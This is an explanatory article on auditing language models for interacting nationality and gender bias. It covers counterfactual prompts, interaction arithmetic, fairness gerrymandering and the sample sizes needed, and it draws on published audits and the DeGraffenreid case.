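# How nationality and gender interact in the decisions of language models, and why testing one attribute at a time can miss it

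## What it means for nationality and gender to interact

People use large language models to suggest jobs, score applicants and assess claims, and the answers can change with the nationality or gender of the person in the prompt. These two attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. For example, a model might approve women less often than men when the applicants come from one country, but equally often when they come from another. Most tests for bias measure the effect of one attribute at a time, so they can miss this interaction.

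A user might tell a language model that a friend has just lost her job, that she will have to go back to Mexico if she can't find a new one, and that she needs ideas for work while she is still in the United States. The user might then send the message three more times, once with "he" in place of "she", once with Switzerland in place of Mexico, and once with both changes. None of the four messages includes the friend's schooling, experience or previous occupation, so if the suggestions differ between versions by more than chance, only the country and the pronoun can account for it. Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, sent messages of this kind to OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's LLaMA, and Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025), in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, extended the design to Spanish and German.

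### How a bias audit works

An experiment like this is called a bias audit. The researcher writes a prompt with a blank wherever an attribute would appear, then fills the blanks with each label in turn. The resulting prompts, called a counterfactual set, differ only in their labels, so the labels must have caused any systematic change in the answer. The method is older than language models. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago, and résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) built on that work and put a language model in the employer's place.

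A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one answer per prompt is weak evidence. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Salinas and colleagues set it to 0.8, sent every version of the message 50 times and compared how often each kind of job came up. They also wrote three paraphrases of the message, since small changes of wording can shift the results. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, where repeating a prompt adds almost no information, so they used many different prompts instead. They scored 24,024 pairs of applicants per model across about 6,000 real job postings. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name.

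For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest of the 14 models, both applicants in most pairs got the same verdict, so those pairs carry no information about race. The model called back only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference is 510 of 24,024 pairs, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. This comparison is a single-attribute test, meaning it compares one attribute and ignores or averages over the others.

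The same audit tests gender in the same way. Out of 48,048 pairs, 1,750 favoured the man and 827 the woman, a gap of 1.92 percentage points. Half of those pairs have Black names and half have White names. The gap could be 1.92 points in each half, or nearly four points in one half and zero in the other. Gao and colleagues built all four combinations of race and gender, so their data could distinguish these cases, but they discuss only one race gap and one gender gap per model.

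Some of the differences an audit finds come from its own design. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five current models, asking for judgments on job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. In standardised units, that is about twice the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, though the two could be equal within the margin of error.

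A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in some of the rankings to check their method. It recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50 but could not distinguish the smallest planted disparities from zero. Their result therefore limits how large any bias could be but does not rule one out. When they presented four copies of one application side by side under four names, the models ranked them equal every time. The models did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and when asked, they usually identified the request as a bias test. These ties are therefore weak evidence about how the same models would rank applicants whose records actually differ.

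### Nationality, origin, ethnicity and migration status

Studies of "nationality bias" do not all vary the same attribute. Strictly, nationality is membership of a state, as recorded in a passport. Country of origin is looser. IOM, the United Nations agency for migration, defines it for people who have migrated as the country of their nationality or of their former habitual residence. A woman who grew up in Colombia and later became a Spanish citizen can thus have Colombia as her country of origin and Spain as her nationality. Ethnicity is based on shared descent, language or culture rather than citizenship. Migration status is the legal basis on which someone lives in a country, such as a work visa, permanent residence or refugee protection. The word "migrant" itself has no universally accepted definition, according to a note on IOM's *Who we are* page.

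The job message at the start mixes several of these. The country appears only as the place the friend would have to return to, which implies foreign origin and a right to stay that depends on finding work. Salinas and colleagues call this nationality, while Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues use both "country of origin" and "nationality" for the same manipulation. When discussing the results for Mexico, Salinas and colleagues cite the history of discrimination against Mexican Americans, an ethnic group that includes many US citizens, whose right to stay does not depend on a job.

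An audit can fairly compare Mexico with Switzerland because both versions contain the same clause about going back. The version without a country drops that clause, and with it the hint about migration status, so comparing it with a named-country version is not fair. Salinas and colleagues expected the no-country version to land near the average of the others, but it was an outlier. That difference cannot be attributed to nationality alone. Audits that change names to signal race, like the two hiring audits above, vary a different attribute, and their results apply to nationality only by analogy.

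### DeGraffenreid v. General Motors

The problem of combined attributes came up in American employment law long before anyone audited a language model. In January 1974 General Motors laid off workers at its St. Louis plant by seniority, starting with the most recently hired. Five Black women sued the company and the United Automobile Workers. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the plant had employed only one Black woman, a janitor, before 1970. It hired six Black women for production work in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. The layoffs reached everyone hired after May 24, 1968, so every Black woman in production lost her job. The plaintiffs argued that the seniority rule prolonged the effects of earlier discrimination against them as Black women.

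In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri held that it could examine the suit for race discrimination or for sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It ruled for General Motors on the sex claim, partly because the company had hired women for years before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, though those women were white. The court accepted that the plaintiffs had stated a race claim but dismissed it without prejudice, which left them free to bring it again. It suggested that they join another suit against General Motors that concerned race alone, although they had already objected that their case was not purely about race.

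The court cleared the company of sex discrimination and left the race question to be decided elsewhere, so it never asked how Black women in particular had fared. People often retell the case, not quite accurately, as if the court had found no discrimination by either race or sex. On appeal, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit did "not subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning. It upheld part of the judgment on other grounds and sent part of the case back.

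In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) used the ruling to introduce the idea of intersectionality. She criticized what she called the single-axis framework, which treats race and sex as separate sources of disadvantage. Courts that think this way take white women's experience as the standard case of sex discrimination and Black men's experience as the standard case of race discrimination. Such courts protect a Black woman only as far as her experience matches that of either group.

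Crenshaw set a second case beside it, *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, in which a court made nearly the opposite mistake. It held that a plaintiff who complained of discrimination as a Black woman could not represent women in general. She therefore could not use the company's overall figures on women and had to argue from the figures on Black women alone, who were too few to yield a statistical case. (Someone auditing a language model has it easier here, since more prompts will always produce more data on a small group.)

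Crenshaw writes that Black women sometimes face the discrimination that white women face, and sometimes the kind that Black men face. Often they face both, with combined effects, and sometimes they face discrimination specific to Black women, which is not the sum of the other two. This account is broader than a much-quoted line earlier in the paper, which says that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", so she is not claiming that every such harm exceeds the sum of its parts. The General Motors figures cannot show which of these happened in St. Louis, because they cover only one group, and the question needs comparable figures for all four combinations of race and gender.

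### The arithmetic of an interaction

Suppose a model approves or rejects applications from men and women of two nationalities, A and B, and that it approves the following shares.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality A | 60% | 55% |
| Nationality B | 50% | 45% |

Each combination of attribute values, such as "woman of nationality B", is a cell. An attribute's main effect is the change in the outcome when that attribute changes, averaged over all values of the other attribute. Approval is 5 points lower for women than for men in both nationalities, so the main effect of gender is −5. It is 10 points lower for B than for A among both men and women, so the main effect of nationality is −10.

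The additive prediction for a cell is the outcome to expect if the effects of its attributes simply add. The model approves 60% of men of A. The effect of gender lowers that by 5 points and the effect of nationality by 10, so the additive prediction for women of B is 45%. The model approves 45% of them, so nationality and gender do not interact, even though women of B have the lowest approval rate of the four groups, 15 points below men of A.

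Now change the last figure from 45% to 35%. The other three cells have not moved, so the gaps among them still predict 45% for women of B. The model approves 10 points fewer, and that shortfall is the interaction. The same number comes from comparing the two gender gaps:

(35 − 50) − (55 − 60) = −15 − (−5) = −10

The calculation gives the same result if we start with nationality. The nationality gap is 10 points among men and 20 among women, so the interaction is again −10. On the arithmetic alone, we could equally call this a gender bias that is stronger against B or a nationality bias that is stronger against women.

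Researchers measure the size of an interaction in different ways, and the figures are not interchangeable. *Intersectional equity in health care*, a study of gender and education in northern Sweden, starts from the most privileged group, as the sum above does. It splits the gap between women with little education and men with a lot of education into a gender gap, an education gap and an excess beyond those two. The same method splits the 25-point gap between men of A and women of B in the changed table into 5 points, 10 points and an excess of 10.

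*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the overall average instead, which is 50% in the changed table. Women as a whole are 5 points below that average and applicants of nationality B are 7.5 points below it, so the predicted rate for women of nationality B is 37.5%. The actual rate is 35%, which is 2.5 points lower. In a table of four equally large cells, this gap is always a quarter of the figure from the first method. Both figures are zero when the effects add, so the two methods agree on whether there is an interaction and differ only in how they measure its size.

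Whether nationality and gender interact also depends on the scale. The first table shows no interaction in percentage points but a slight one in ratios, because women of A get approval 92% as often as men of A, while women of B get it 90% as often as men of B. Rahul and colleagues define interaction on the additive scale, which uses differences in percentage points.

### A disparity is not yet an interaction

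Reports on biased models often conflate two claims. The first is that a combined group gets worse results than other groups. This is an intersectional disparity, a term that covers any difference in outcome between combined groups, whatever its cause. The second is that the attributes interact. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues, for instance, describe the country and gender biases they found as compounded rather than simply additive. But their bias scores measure how far a model's job suggestions depart from a perfectly even spread, and that distance can grow even when the two biases simply add together.

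The original table has a disparity with no interaction. There can also be an interaction with no disparity between two of the groups. If approval is 60% for men of A, 45% for women of A, 50% for men of B and 45% for women of B, addition predicts 35% for women of B, so the interaction is plus 10 points. It reduces the disadvantage that addition predicts for women of B, who are approved at the same rate as women of A.

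An applicant who faces a 45% chance where someone else faces 60% loses 15 points whether or not the effects add, but the difference matters to an engineer trying to repair the model. In the original table, raising women by 5 points and applicants of B by 10 brings every group to 60%. In the changed table, the average gender gap is 10 points and the average nationality gap is 15. Raising women by 10 points and applicants of B by 15 closes both average gaps but leaves the interaction at −10 points, with men of A and women of B at 60% and women of A and men of B at 65%.

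As a social theory, intersectionality covers much more than a number like this can express. It concerns how systems of power such as racism and patriarchy shape one another and people's lives, and it aims to change those systems. Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023), in *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, reviewed 30 papers on fairness in AI and found that researchers overwhelmingly reduced the theory to fairness scores for demographic subgroups and said little about social context. Ovalle and colleagues do not reject such scores, but they want researchers to also ask what produces the inequality. In their audits, Rahul and colleagues call their statistical criterion a working definition rather than the theory's own, and Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues say that by "intersectional" they mean bias between subgroups, not the critical framework.

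The difference between the theory and the statistic also means that an interaction of zero does not refute the theory. *Understanding unequal ageing*, an article on health inequality, argues this against scholars who treat intersectionality as a hypothesis that such a result would falsify. Health differs widely between groups that combine class, age, sex and ethnicity, and most of that difference is additive. By the same reasoning, intersectional analysis is appropriate for the first table, where women of nationality B are 15 points behind men of nationality A and the interaction is exactly zero.

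## How testing one attribute at a time hides a difference

An auditor who tests only for gender gets one number, the gap between all the men and all the women in the test. That number is a weighted average of the gender gaps within each nationality, where each nationality's weight is its share of the applicants:

overall gender gap = (share of A × gender gap in A) + (share of B × gender gap in B) + …

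This assumes that every nationality has the same proportion of women, which an auditor who writes the prompts can arrange. The average can be small even when some gaps are large. The gaps may point in opposite directions, the auditor may have given all the weight to one nationality, or the only nationality with a large gap may have little weight.

### Opposite gaps cancel out

Suppose a model approves applicants at the following rates, with equal numbers in each cell.

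| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality A | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Nationality B | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Average | 55% | 55% | |

The model approves 55% of men and 55% of women, so it passes a gender test. It also approves 55% of applicants from each country, so it passes a nationality test. Yet the approval rate for women from country A is 10 points lower than for men from A, while for women from country B it is 10 points higher than for men from B. Both main effects are zero, but the interaction is 10 − (−10) = 20 points. Running either test on ten times as many prompts wouldn't reveal this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of an average gap that is zero.

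The cancellation is exact only because the two nationalities are equally common. If 70% of the applicants came from A, the model would approve 57% of men and 53% of women. If 30% came from A, it would approve 53% of men and 57% of women. Three auditors testing the same model on these different applicant pools could therefore reach different conclusions without making an arithmetic mistake: one would find a bias against women, another a bias against men, and the third no bias.

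Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018). In their example, the most extreme possible, half of a population is Black and half white, and half of each race are women. A classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the Black people and half of the white people, but it accepts either everyone or no one in each combination of race and gender. This can happen without anyone intending it. If engineers require a learning algorithm to equalise the rates for men and women and for each race, it can do so by accepting more people from one combination and fewer from another.

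Kearns and colleagues proposed checking combinations of attributes as well. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) sets out one version of the rule. Each group's score is the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, multiplied by the group's share of the population. The classifier passes if no group's score exceeds a chosen limit, γ. In the example, men, women, Black people and white people each score zero, but each of the four combinations of race and gender scores 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

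This kind of check takes much more work when there are many attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 cells, or 59,048 groups if a group can be defined by only some of the attributes. But 25 nationalities and two genders make only 50 cells, so an auditor can check them all.

### A real case: résumés and occupations

Cancellation also happens in real models, although the clearest case concerns gender and occupation rather than gender and nationality. In *Automating inequality?* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, November 16, 2026), researchers at Bocconi University had language models write résumés and then screen them. Elass (2024) had registered the plan two and a half years earlier in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. The plan included three versions of the prompt, describing the job seeker as a woman, as a man or without stating a gender.

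The published experiment covered 98 occupations in the US labour market, according to *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026). The six models were Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 3, GPT 5.4 and DeepSeek 3.2. Together they wrote 35,280 résumés, an average of 60 per model for each occupation.

Across all occupations, women and men received almost the same scores. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where they hold more than 80%. In a simulated first round of selection, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to advance in the most male-dominated occupations. A small difference in scores can have this large an effect because many candidates are close to the cutoff.

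The differences in recommended salary did not cancel out. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended on average 1.6% less for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 in occupations with an especially wide pay gap. A test of gender alone would therefore have found the salary bias but missed the score bias in the same models.

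Antipov describes two causes of the gaps in scores. The models sometimes scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. The models also wrote more about friendliness and helping colleagues in women's résumés than in men's. Even after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct signs of gender, a separate program could use the wording to identify which gender the model had been writing for, with 81% accuracy. An audit that changes only the stated gender on a fixed résumé detects only the first cause.

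Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, an outside expert quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks the cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. That is plausible, since audits of mostly male and mostly female occupations could find opposite gaps in the same model. Carrasco Farré also says that a model can look fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. The reported figures don't quite show this, because a gap that changes sign as the share of women rises is probably close to zero in some occupations in between.

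Gaps that run in opposite directions are also hard to fix with a single correction. Raising every woman's score by 2.7% would roughly close the gap in the most male-dominated occupations and double the opposite gap in the most female-dominated ones. The researchers could not make a correction that small by instructing the models. Asking them to be neutral changed almost nothing, and asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, whatever the occupation.

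Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes that the study did not follow real recruitment, and that its results varied by model and by how the prompt conveyed gender. When the researchers used names instead of stating the gender, five of the six models still recommended lower salaries for women in occupations with a wide pay gap, but GPT 5.4 did the opposite.

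*Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* found a similar dependence on occupation using more than 14,000 synthetic CVs representative of the Mexican labour market. The experiment changed only each candidate's name and reported gender. In traditionally masculine roles, the model gave female candidates higher scores when the CV presented them as men. Gender gaps clearly can reverse and cancel, but neither experiment compared nationalities, so these results don't show how often that happens between one nationality and another.

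### Testing gender on one nationality only

An auditor who wants to isolate the effect of gender may hold everything else constant, including nationality, by giving every applicant the same nationality or stating none. To test nationality, the auditor holds gender constant, for example by comparing only men. Suppose the model's approval rates are as follows.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality A | 60% | 60% |
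| Nationality B | 55% | 40% |

The gender test compares men and women from A and finds no gap. The nationality test compares only men and finds a gap of 5 points. Combining these results gives an expected approval rate of 55% for women from B, but the model approves only 40% of them. The auditor misses this 15-point difference because neither test includes women from B. With 25 nationalities, this design tests men of every nationality but only women of the reference nationality, which covers 26 of the 50 combinations of nationality and gender.

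Leaving nationality unstated doesn't solve the problem. A model may treat applicants with no stated nationality differently from those of any named nationality, as happened with Salinas and colleagues' no-country message, so a gender gap measured this way may not be typical. The gender gaps in the Bocconi study also may not hold for applicants identified as foreign in the prompt, because its prompts were in English and its reference was the US labour market.

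Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025), in *HINTER*, measured how often changing one attribute at a time misses an effect that appears when two change together. HInter is a program that edits existing texts and checks whether a language model's answer changes. It works as follows:

1. It searches a text for words that refer to race, gender or body. The dictionary comes from a collection of 150,000 annotated social media posts.
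2. It replaces one of these words to make a single-attribute version, or two words from different categories to make a combined version.
3. It compares the grammatical structure of each edited text with the original and discards the text if the two don't match. This step removed about 129 million of 132 million edits.
4. It gives the original and the edited texts to the model. If the answer changes, HInter records an error. The error is "hidden" if the combined edit changes the answer but neither of the single edits does.

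One of the texts was a film review that mentioned "people" who make the world laugh and, later, "British moviegoers". GPT-3.5 classified the review as negative. It gave the same answer when HInter changed "British" to "Pakistani", and again when HInter changed only "people" to "trans women". With both changes, it classified the review as positive. (Souani and colleagues count the first change as one of race, though it is just as much a change of nationality.)

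The experiment used 18 models, all old by late 2026: GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and 16 smaller models from the BERT family. The researchers had trained the BERT models separately for each of four legal tasks. One task was to identify which human rights articles a state had violated, and the other three were to sort contract clauses, US Supreme Court opinions and EU laws by subject. Only GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 performed a fifth task, judging whether film reviews were positive or negative.

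Of the combined edits that passed the grammar check, 14.61% changed the model's answer. About one in six of those errors (16.62%) were hidden, meaning that no single edit changed the answer on its own. The hidden share ranged from 6.64% for RoBERTa to 38.46% for Legal-BERT, and from about 12% for contract clauses to 28% for film reviews.

Souani and colleagues also checked the reverse, and the miss rates were nearly the same. Combined edits missed 16.6% of the single-attribute errors, and single edits missed 17.0% of the combined ones. Their headline comparison is a little misleading because it uses counts. Single edits missed 57,160 errors and combined edits missed 11,705, which they describe as a fivefold difference, but there were nearly five times as many combined errors to miss. An auditor who tested only combinations against the original text would therefore also overlook about one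 in six single-attribute errors.

Single edits miss the hidden errors only because HInter always starts from the original text. If it had started from the "Pakistani" version of the film review, the single edit from "people" to "trans women" would have changed the answer from negative to positive. The same holds for every hidden error, because the first edit leaves the answer unchanged, so the second must change it. Repeating a gender test within each nationality would catch such cases.

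The 16.62% is not a reliable measure of the share of errors that involve an interaction, partly because HInter treats any change of answer as bias, even if the edit has altered the text's meaning. In one of its examples, the edit changes a reviewer's description of a cartoon from "funny and cute" to "funny and manly", which is an odd description of a cartoon and does not refer to a person.

The other reason is that the model's answer is a category, which can change suddenly even when the effects behind it simply add. Suppose a model labels a review positive if its internal score is at least 50. The original review scores 40, and each edit adds 6 points. One edit brings the score to 46 and both bring it to 52, so the answer changes only when HInter makes both edits. HInter would record a hidden error even though the effects on the score are additive. The figure is better evidence about testing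 methods, since it shows how often single edits from a fixed starting point miss a change in the answer that the combined edit produces.

### A large gap in one nationality out of many

The auditor could instead test men and women of every nationality and pool the results. This covers every combination of nationality and gender, but a large gap between men and women of one nationality can almost disappear in the average.

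Suppose an audit includes 100 men and 100 women from each of 25 nationalities. The model approves 35% of the women from one nationality and 60% of every other group. The gender gap within that nationality is 25 percentage points, but the pooled gap is only 1 point, because the model approves 60% of all men and 59% of all women. A model with a 1-point gap in every nationality would produce the same pooled gap.

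Pooling can also make the gap statistically undetectable, even though it gives a larger sample. With 2,500 applicants of each gender, the pooled gap has a standard error (its typical random error) of about 1.4 points, so a gap of 1 point could easily be chance. The affected nationality has only 200 applicants, and the standard error there is about 6.8 points. But its gap is 25 points, or 3.7 standard errors, which is strong evidence of a real difference. (An auditor who checks 25 nationalities separately needs a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, but this gap would still pass.)

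The dilution is worse if the test reflects the real mix of applicants and the affected nationality is rare. If that nationality makes up 1% of applicants, a 25-point gap adds only a quarter of a point to the average.

Checking combinations of attributes can still miss a difference that affects a small group. The rule from Kearns and colleagues multiplies each group's difference from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, so small groups get little weight. Foulds and colleagues give the example of a model that gives a favourable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half of the population, its score under the rule is 0.175. At a tenth of the population the score falls to 0.063, and at a hundredth to about 0.007, although the two rates haven't changed. With a limit of 0.01, the model would fail in the first two populations and pass in the third.

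Kearns and colleagues used the weighting because they wanted to guarantee that a result from a sample would hold for the whole population, and a sample usually contains too few members of a small group to learn much about them. This reason is weaker for audits of language models, since a researcher can write as many prompts about applicants from Luxembourg as about applicants from India.

Foulds and colleagues propose a measure called differential fairness, which does not depend on group size. It compares the probability of each outcome between every pair of groups and defines ε as the natural logarithm of the largest ratio. If all groups are treated equally, ε is 0. In the example, the largest ratio is 80% to 10%, or 8, so ε is about 2.08 however small the minority is.

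If all the combinations of nationality and gender are within a given ε of one another under differential fairness, then so are men and women overall, and so are the nationalities overall. The rate for women as a whole is an average of the rates for women of each nationality, and an average can't be more extreme than the numbers that go into it. The reverse isn't true, as the cancellation table shows. A high ε across the combinations reveals an intersectional disparity, but it doesn't show whether the cause is an interaction or two effects that add together.

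### When single-attribute tests are enough

If the effects of nationality and gender simply add, the gender gap is the same in every nationality. Pooling nationalities then can't cancel opposite gaps or dilute a large gap in one nationality, and the choice of reference nationality doesn't matter. Single-attribute tests that include equal numbers from every combination of nationality and gender are enough to predict the outcome for each combination.

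For example, the approval rates in the first table above are 60%, 55%, 50% and 45%, which average 52.5%. The rate for women is 2.5 points below that average, and the rate for applicants of nationality B is 5 points below it. The prediction for women of nationality B is therefore 52.5 − 2.5 − 5 = 45%, which is correct, and the same method gives the right answer for the other three cells. If the effects add up in this way, the method needs fewer values than there are cells, and the gap grows with the number of nationalities. With 25 nationalities, one starting rate, one gender effect and 24 nationality effects determine all 50 cells.

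The auditor still has to add the effects together. Suppose a company tolerates gaps of up to 5 points, and its model has gender and nationality gaps of 4 points each. The model passes both tests, yet women of the less favoured nationality are 8 points behind men of the more favoured one.

A bigger difficulty is that the averages can't show whether the effects add. Here is the additive table again, next to another model's results.

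| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Men of A | 60% | 65% |
| Women of A | 55% | 50% |
| Men of B | 50% | 45% |
| Women of B | 45% | 50% |

Both models approve 55% of men, 50% of women, 57.5% of applicants from A and 47.5% of applicants from B. In the first model, women's approval rate is 5 percentage points lower than men's in both nationalities. In the second, it is 15 points lower among applicants from A and 5 points higher among applicants from B. An auditor who has only the averages can't tell the two models apart, and needs the approval rate for each combination of nationality and gender to check whether the additive prediction is right.

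## How to tell an interaction from two effects that add up

An auditor who has the approval rate for every combination of nationality and gender can check whether the effects add by fitting a regression with an interaction term. With two nationalities and two genders, the equation is

approval = b₀ + b₁ × woman + b₂ × B + b₃ × (woman × B)

Here "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men, and "B" is 1 for applicants of nationality B and 0 for those of nationality A. Their product is 1 only for women of nationality B, so its coefficient, b₃, measures how far the approval rate for those women is from the additive prediction. These are the rates from the earlier example of an interaction, with their averages.

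| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality A | 60% | 55% | 57.5% |
| Nationality B | 50% | 35% | 42.5% |
| Average | 55% | 45% | 50% |

The regression gives b₀ = 60, b₁ = −5, b₂ = −10 and b₃ = −10, which matches the result of comparing the two gender gaps. In a real audit the rates come from a limited number of answers, so b₃ is almost never exactly zero. The auditor has to test whether it is further from zero than chance would explain.

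The coefficient b₁ is the gender gap among applicants of A, −5. It is easy to mistake for the main effect of gender, which is the average gap over both nationalities, −10. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2023) avoids this problem by coding each attribute as −0.5 and +0.5 instead of 0 and 1. The first two slopes are then the main effects, −10 and −15, and the interaction is still −10. A reader's comment under the post describes a hospital study that made this mistake. The coefficient for good leadership was about +1, and its interaction with large hospitals was about −1. The study concluded that leadership helps everywhere and helps more in small hospitals. By these estimates, it helps only in small ones, because the two coefficients roughly cancel in large ones.

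The interaction contrast does the same job without a baseline group:

contrast = cell mean − nationality mean − gender mean + grand mean

For women of B it is 35 − 42.5 − 45 + 50 = −2.5, a quarter of b₃.

The choice matters more when there are many nationalities. In the earlier example of a diluted gap, a model approves 35% of the women from one of 25 nationalities and 60% of everyone else. An auditor who happens to pick that nationality as the baseline gets 24 interaction coefficients of +25 points, one for each nationality where nothing unusual happens. The contrast is −12 for the affected women, +12 for the men of the same nationality, and half a point up or down in every other cell. (The +12 does not mean that the model favours those men. The contrasts within a nationality always sum to zero, so a shortfall for the women appears as a surplus for the men.)

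An auditor may also want a single figure for how much the interaction matters overall. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (Bénesse, Gamboa and colleagues, 2021) splits the variance of a model's output into the part due to each attribute alone and the part due to attributes jointly. In the table above, nationality accounts for 64% of the variance between the four cells, gender for 29% and the interaction for 7%. When opposite gaps cancel exactly, the interaction accounts for all of the variance.

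### The answer depends on the scale

The earlier table showed no interaction in differences but a slight one in ratios. Results on the two scales can differ much more, as they do for these approval rates.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality A | 80% | 40% |
| Nationality B | 40% | 20% |

The model approves women half as often as men in both nationalities, so there is no interaction when measured by ratios. In percentage points, the gender gap is 40 for A and 20 for B. If the effects of gender and nationality added up, the model would approve 80 − 40 − 40 = 0% of women from B. It approves 20% of them, so the interaction is plus 20 points.

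The groups can also be compared by their odds, meaning the number approved divided by the number rejected. For A, the odds are 4 for men and 0.67 for women, so the women's odds are one sixth of the men's. For B, the odds are 0.67 for men and 0.25 for women, so the women's odds are three eighths of the men's. The second ratio is 2.25 times the first, so there is an interaction on this scale too.

VanderWeele and Knol (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Interaction* that if two attributes both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of two scales, because effects that add up exactly in percentage points cannot also multiply exactly as ratios. A reader who is told that nationality and gender interact, but not on which scale, therefore learns little more than that both affect the outcome.

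The sign of the interaction can also change. In the tutorial's main example, the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor had worked with asbestos, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The risk with both is 3 percentage points higher than the sum of the separate effects would give, so the interaction is positive in percentage points. That risk is 41 times the lowest one, but multiplying the two separate ratios gives about 53, so the interaction is negative in ratios.

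VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, but always including differences for a practical reason: they show how many people are affected. In the table above, approving women at the same rate as men would give 40 more approvals per 100 women of A and 20 more per 100 women of B. The ratios are the same for both groups, so reporting them alone would suggest that the two groups lose equally.

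Some auditors choose a scale without noticing, by using logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes. It works with the logarithm of the odds, so its interaction term tests whether the odds ratio between women and men is the same for every nationality. The gender gap in percentage points can therefore differ widely between nationalities even when the regression shows no interaction. If a language model gives women half the odds of approval that it gives men of the same nationality, the gap is 17 points where it approves 50% of the men, but only 2 points where it approves 98% of them.

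If women do worse than men in one nationality and better in another, the interaction does not depend on the scale, because no rescaling that keeps the rates in order can make the two gaps equal. If neither attribute's effect changes direction, some rescaling will remove the interaction. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* sets out this distinction, which comes from the theory of measurement. The opposite gaps that cancel in a single-attribute test are therefore also the interactions that are hardest to explain by the choice of scale.

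### How much data an interaction needs

An interaction is harder to detect than a main effect of the same size. Take an audit with N answers, divided equally among the four cells, and let σ be the standard deviation of answers within a cell. The main effect of gender is the difference between two averages of N/2 answers each, so its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction combines four averages of N/4 answers each, and its standard error is

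√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect, and halving a standard error takes four times as much data. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect therefore takes four times the sample, and detecting one half as large takes 16 times.

Even simple audits need many answers. If a model approves about half of all applicants, a single decision has a standard deviation of about 50 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gender gap with 80% probability then takes about 3,100 answers. Detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 12,500, and a 2.5-point interaction about 50,000.

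How much more data the interaction needs depends on its shape, as these cases from Gelman's post show.

| Gap in A | Gap in B | Main effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |

If the gender gaps for two nationalities are equal and opposite, the main effect of gender is zero and the gaps can be detected only as an interaction. Such reversals are relatively easy to detect, but *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a guide for psychologists, warns that interactions are often modest in size.

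A small audit also exaggerates the interactions it finds. Gelman considers a study that has an 80% chance of detecting its main effect, with an interaction half as large as that effect. The study has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and the estimates that reach significance average more than three times the true value. If an audit was barely large enough to measure the gender gap, a significant interaction is therefore likely to be an overestimate, and failing to find one is weak evidence that the effects add.

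Auditors of language models have an advantage here, because 50,000 prompts cost far less than 50,000 human participants. They can also put the same application through all four combinations, which removes the differences between applications from σ. But asking the same question again is not the same as asking a new one. If the interaction varies from one prompt template to another, its standard error is roughly

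√(variance between templates / number of templates + variance between repeats / number of answers)

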